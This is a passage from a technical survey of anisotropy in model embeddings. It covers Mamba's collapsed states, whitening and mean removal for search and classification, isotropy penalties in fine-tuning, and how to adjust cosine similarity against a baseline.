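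Most of the convolutional networks were isotropic too. The exception was ResNet-50, whose mean cosine fell towards its deeper layers. Batch normalisation can remove a common shift, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it.

This contrast is consistent with attention causing anisotropy but does not establish it. One of the five convolution-based networks, CvT, is a vision transformer with added convolutions, yet it was also isotropic. The other four differ from the transformers in their activation functions, normalisation and training as well. Godey and colleagues also flattened each convolutional network's output into a single vector per image, while a transformer has a separate vector for every patch. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to replace it with convolution in one architecture and keep everything else the same.

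Image encoders also differ in anisotropy. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compares three by mean cosine and by the share of variance in the first principal component. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, was the most anisotropic, followed by BLIP2, another model of images and text, and then DINOv3, which learns from images alone. All three are usually transformers, so attention doesn't explain the ranking. Training with text might explain it, but three models are too few to tell, especially since they differ in many other ways.

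### Mamba, a language model without attention

Mamba is a language model that reads text with a recurrence in place of attention. It keeps a state $h_t$, which it updates at each token:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t u_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ writes the new input $u_t$ into the state, and $C_t$ reads out the result, $y_t$. Further layers then turn $y_t$ into the token's output.

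Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested a trained Mamba with 130 million parameters. The mean cosine between the raw final states of different sentences was 0.9999, and ten sentences on topics from cats to quantum mechanics gave almost the same values in the first eight coordinates. Wagh and Singh hypothesize, but have not tested, that the state decays slowly under $A_t$ while $B_t$ pushes every input in roughly the same direction, so the shared part builds up. This would resemble the way averaging in attention amplifies an existing shift.

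The value is less exceptional next to a transformer. On 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark, Wagh and Singh also measured RoBERTa, which is about the same size:

| Sentence vector | Mean cosine | Shift relative to variance, $\bar c/(1-\bar c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, raw final state | 0.9992 | 1,249 |
| Mamba, average of token outputs | 0.9966 | 293 |
| RoBERTa, first token | 0.9985 | 666 |
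| RoBERTa, average of tokens | 0.9839 | 61 |

The choice of sentences affects the result as much as the choice of frames does in speech. For the ten unrelated sentences, the averaged Mamba outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453, compared with 0.9966 on the benchmark. Many of the benchmark's pairs are close in meaning, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

Wagh and Singh call the raw states collapsed because a classifier trained on them to judge whether sentences are grammatical gave all 1,043 test sentences the same label. They argue that the classifier's input was effectively constant. But another classifier trained on the same kind of state distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, which would be impossible if the input contained no usable differences. As in Qwen3-8B, a small part of the variance can carry information that the mean cosine does not reflect.

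The Mamba result shows that a language model can have an extreme common shift without attention. It is weaker evidence about transformer hidden states, because the shift is in Mamba's raw state, which is its internal memory, and the closer equivalent of a transformer's hidden states is Mamba's token outputs. The study also has no untrained baseline, so the shift could come from the recurrence, from training or from both.

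## Whether correcting anisotropy improves a model

Researchers can transform a model's vectors before comparing them, fine-tune the model so that it produces different vectors, or add a penalty on anisotropy to the training loss. Transforming the vectors takes little compute and often improves similarity search. Penalties have mostly failed to help, and in some classification experiments the less isotropic models did better.

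### Centring, standardising and whitening

Take a cloud with mean (10,0) and covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both coordinates have a variance of 5, but they are correlated, so the cloud is stretched along a diagonal. The eigenvalues are 9 in the direction (1,1) and 1 in the direction (1,−1). Two vectors from this cloud, (14,2) and (12,4), have a cosine of 0.98.

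Subtracting the mean gives (4,2) and (2,4), and the cosine drops to 0.8. Standardising then divides both coordinates by $\sqrt5$, so the cosine stays at 0.8. Whitening instead divides the part of each vector along a principal direction by the square root of that direction's eigenvalue, here 3 and 1. It does this by multiplying the centred vectors by

$$W=\Sigma^{-1/2}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

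The vectors become (2,0) and (0,2), with a cosine of 0. The new covariance matrix, $W\Sigma W$, is the identity matrix, so the cloud is perfectly isotropic by IsoScore. Other versions of whitening differ from this one only by a rotation, so they give the same cosines.

Whitening enlarges weak directions relative to strong ones, whether or not the weak ones carry useful information. If only 10 of 768 directions are useful, those 10 hold 1.3% of the variance after whitening. Deleting a few leading components, as Mu and Viswanath did with word vectors, keeps the remaining directions at their original sizes.

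### Similarity and search

Whitening improved the sentence vectors of earlier language models. In *WhiteningBERT* (2021), it raised the average score on seven tests of sentence similarity from 61.8 to 68.2 for BERT-large and from 39.4 to 67.6 for T5-large.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 text encoders on seven sets of sentence pairs. In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Removing the ten leading principal directions from these encoders' embeddings raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten encoders, it lowered the correlation by 0.014, so their leading directions probably carried useful information.

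Some other measures, such as one that compares only the rank order of the coordinates, also outperformed cosine on the nine uneven encoders. Removing the ten leading directions eliminated 87% of the best alternative's advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%. This advantage had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share of the variance, but only 0.69 with the mean cosine. GPT-2, an extreme case, accounts for part of that difference, but the result still fits the speech experiments, where search worked despite a common shift.

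Even after correction, the uneven encoders scored below the ten well-spread ones, which averaged 0.60 without it. Most of the well-spread encoders had gone through contrastive fine-tuning, which makes the spread more even. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured an IsoScore of 0.019 for BERT-large's first-token vectors and 0.161 for SimCSE, a contrastively fine-tuned version of the same model. Those scores correspond to about 20 and 166 directions in use. The score also depends on which vector is measured, since averaging BERT's token vectors gave 0.097 without fine-tuning.

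Whitening helps less when a model has already been trained for dot-product search. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) organises texts in a tree and searches it. With T5 embeddings, whitening raised the share of relevant passages among the top ten results from 24.2% to 98.6%, but it had little effect on dot-product search when the embeddings were already optimised for it. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) reports that a training-free adjustment that draws on whitening can still improve models of text and images.

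Contrastive fine-tuning often leaves a large shift shared by all embeddings. One likely reason is that its loss usually passes similarities through softmax, which cancels any constant added to all of them. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) removes this shift from the embeddings of 38 models by deleting each vector's component along the mean direction and rescaling the result to length 1. It also tests whitening on five models. The last two columns give the change in average score, in percentage points, over several hundred tasks.

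| Model | Length of mean vector | Mean cosine | Mean direction removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Removing the mean direction improved classification slightly but consistently, with clear gains in 29 of the 38 models and clear losses in none. In search, 22 models clearly improved and four clearly worsened, and one family of five models accounted for most of the total gain. These counts probably overstate the benefit for embedding models in general, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with long mean vectors after noticing that those benefited most.

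The classification gains may not come from removing the shift, because a linear classifier with an adjustable constant can already compensate for it. In the five-model comparison, subtracting the mean without rescaling changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Rescaling afterwards nearly doubles the differences between vectors in multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which can affect a classifier that penalises large weights.

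### Whitening before classification

*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) tested whitening on sentence vectors from eight models, using linear classifiers trained on seven datasets. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of 56 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA. On sentence similarity, whitening helped both models but generally not the fine-tuned embedding models.

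LLaMA's large drops in accuracy may be partly due to small samples. If a sample has fewer vectors than dimensions, whitening based on that sample normally places all the vectors at equal distances from one another, which destroys all information about which sentences were similar. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8% on a dataset of 3,777 sentences, but by only 10 or 11 points on the three datasets with more than 10,000 sentences.

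Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, prove that a network with a fully connected first layer can generalise only from the information in the table of dot products between its training examples, and that whitening removes some of that information. Enlarged noise is a more likely cause of the losses in the five-model comparison. Small samples can't explain them, because Ren and colleagues estimated the covariance from 100,000 sentences.

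### Penalties during fine-tuning

Ding and colleagues tested three methods for making models more isotropic. The first penalises the mean cosine between output vectors. The second, spectrum control, pushes the singular values of the output matrix toward a slowly falling curve. The third trains an extra invertible network to map hidden states to an isotropic Gaussian distribution. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, only two of 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce.

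Spectrum control had the largest effect on isotropy and did the most harm. In multilingual BART it raised the partition-function score from 0.88 to 1.00, but the BLEU score fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English–Romanian translation and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German–English. On some GLUE tasks the model gave every input the same label. This is good evidence against imposing a new spectrum on a trained matrix, but weaker evidence against isotropy, because abruptly changing trained weights can harm a model for other reasons. Coupled Adam, which acts from the start of pretraining, removed nearly all of the common shift with little effect on the loss.

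The IsoScore*-based penalty of Rudman and Eickhoff, called I-STAR, adds a term to the ordinary classification loss $L_{CE}$:

$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^*)$$

IsoScore* is calculated here from the hidden states of all layers together. When λ is positive, the loss falls as these states spread more evenly, so training favours isotropy, while a negative λ favours anisotropy. BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT were fine-tuned with λ between −5 and 5 on nine tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and question answering.

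The reported I-STAR results all use a negative λ. There are 27 results, each averaged over five runs. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, 21 are higher, one is equal and five are lower. The average gain is about 0.35 points, and many individual gains are within the variation between runs. I-STAR also had two additional settings to tune, which gave it more chances to score well by luck. The trend across values of λ is therefore more informative. More isotropic models generally performed worse, most clearly on question answering, textual inference and sentence similarity. A penalty on the mean cosine, which mainly reduces the common shift, lowered 20 of the 27 results.

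However, positive and negative values of λ do not affect a model equally strongly. With the mean-cosine penalty, the last layers of the three models had IsoScore* values of only 0.004 to 0.007 on one task. If the starting values were similar, a negative λ could lower isotropy only slightly, while a positive λ could move the model very far from its pretrained state. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning allows little time for such changes and suggest testing the penalty during pretraining.

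Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025), in *Shrink the longest*, tried to increase isotropy only within each class. Their penalty connects the vectors of a class in the shortest possible tree and favours branches of equal length. In RoBERTa fine-tuned to detect paraphrases, it reduced the top principal component's share of the variance from 83% to 61%, but the score rose only from 0.908 to 0.911. Of the four combinations of model and task, only BERT on grammatical acceptability improved clearly, from 0.575 to 0.588.

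Without the penalty, anisotropy increased during fine-tuning. Kudrjashov and colleagues attribute this partly to a new direction that separates the classes. Making such a direction less dominant can hinder classification.

### Why separate classes make a space uneven

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy and well-separated classes are incompatible. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which is high when vectors are close to others of their own class and far from those of other classes. In their simplified analysis, isotropy requires large distances between all vectors, including those of the same class. They also argue that a perfectly optimised linear classifier would collapse each class to a single point. With two classes, all the vectors would then lie at two points on a line, giving an IsoScore of 0.

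The conflict is gradual when the classes have not collapsed. Suppose two equally common classes in 768 dimensions have different centres, and each is normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction.

| Distance from each centre to the mean | Best linear accuracy | Silhouette score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
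| 30 | Almost 100% | 0.45 | 0.003 |

Isotropy conflicts with tight, widely separated clusters, but classification doesn't strictly need them. A linear classifier can be almost perfect in a nearly isotropic space. But the usual training loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident, so training continues to push the classes apart after nearly every answer is correct.

The conflict also depends on the number of classes. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square have an IsoScore of 1, so the claim of incompatibility isn't true in general. Mickus and colleagues miss such cases because they omit the denominator of a cosine and so consider only the total variance, not how evenly it is spread across directions. The conflict is still severe for typical classifiers, since K fully collapsed classes can vary along at most K − 1 directions, and embeddings often have thousands of dimensions.

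Their experiments agree with the argument. They adjusted sentence and word vectors directly to suit linear classifiers for four tasks. As the silhouette scores rose, the IsoScores fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. But the conditions were favourable, because each vector could move freely, without an encoder that also has to handle new texts, and they measured only the vectors used in training. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover held-out data or classifiers with several nonlinear layers, and that encouraging isotropy might still help a model generalise.

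The argument helps explain why the value of isotropy depends on the task. Search and sentence comparison require distinguishing many degrees of similarity, while clustering texts only requires telling groups apart. According to Mickus and colleagues, Ait-Saada and Nadif found in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023) that strongly anisotropic vectors can produce high-quality text clusters.

This argument fits the instruction-dependent embeddings of gte-Qwen2 and of the two other models with about seven billion parameters that Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested. The three models had IsoScores of 0.005 to 0.014 with instructions for classification or clustering, and 0.03 to 0.11 with instructions for search or sentence similarity. On classification, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 with only the first two of its 3,584 coordinates, slightly more than E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its coordinates. Search performance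 fell faster than classification performance as Tsukagoshi and Sasano removed coordinates.

Whitening can also be adapted to classification by using the covariance within the classes instead of the covariance of all the vectors. In the last row of the table, this would keep the class centres 60 apart, because the variance within each class is already 1 in every direction. Ordinary whitening would shrink that distance to 2, and the typical distance between vectors of different classes would then be only 0.1% greater than between vectors of the same class.

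*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tested a stabilised form of this method with few labelled examples. With vectors from E5-Mistral, it beat a tuned linear classifier in all 16 settings, by 3.1 points on average. With vectors from BGE-large, it did worse in all 16 settings than choosing the class with the nearest average. The paper suggests that the geometry of E5-Mistral explains the difference but does not measure that geometry. Parupudi measured both models and found that E5-Mistral's vectors were unevenly spread and BGE-large's were well spread.

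### Comparing a cosine with its baseline

Researchers who interpret models often use cosine similarity as evidence that two vectors represent similar things. In an anisotropic space, that requires a baseline: the cosines of unrelated inputs in the same model and layer. If $\bar c$ is their average, an observed cosine c can be rescaled as

$$c_{\text{adjusted}}=\frac{c-\bar c}{1-\bar c}$$

Unrelated pairs then score 0 on average, and vectors pointing in the same direction score 1. If all vectors have length 1 and the same component along the mean direction, a pair's score equals its cosine after centring.

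Correcting for the baseline changes a cosine of 0.8 to 0.79 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose baseline is 0.04, but to 0.28 in multilingual-e5-large-instruct, whose baseline is 0.72. The baseline also varies by layer. In GPT-2, a cosine of 0.9 is far above it in the middle layers but below it in the last layer.

The unrelated inputs should also have the same form as the pair of interest. Ren and colleagues found that adding a classification instruction to each sentence lengthened the mean vector of multilingual-e5-large-instruct from 0.85 to 0.93. That raises the baseline to 0.86, so a pair with a cosine of 0.8 would be less similar than average. The language of the texts mattered much less. The mean vector had length 0.85 for English and 0.84 for a mixture of ten languages.

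The average cosine doesn't adequately describe unrelated pairs when their cosines are unevenly spread. In the earlier example with one coordinate at ±50, the average is 0, but about half of unrelated pairs have a cosine near 0.77. Researchers can therefore also report the share of unrelated pairs with a higher cosine than the pair they are studying.
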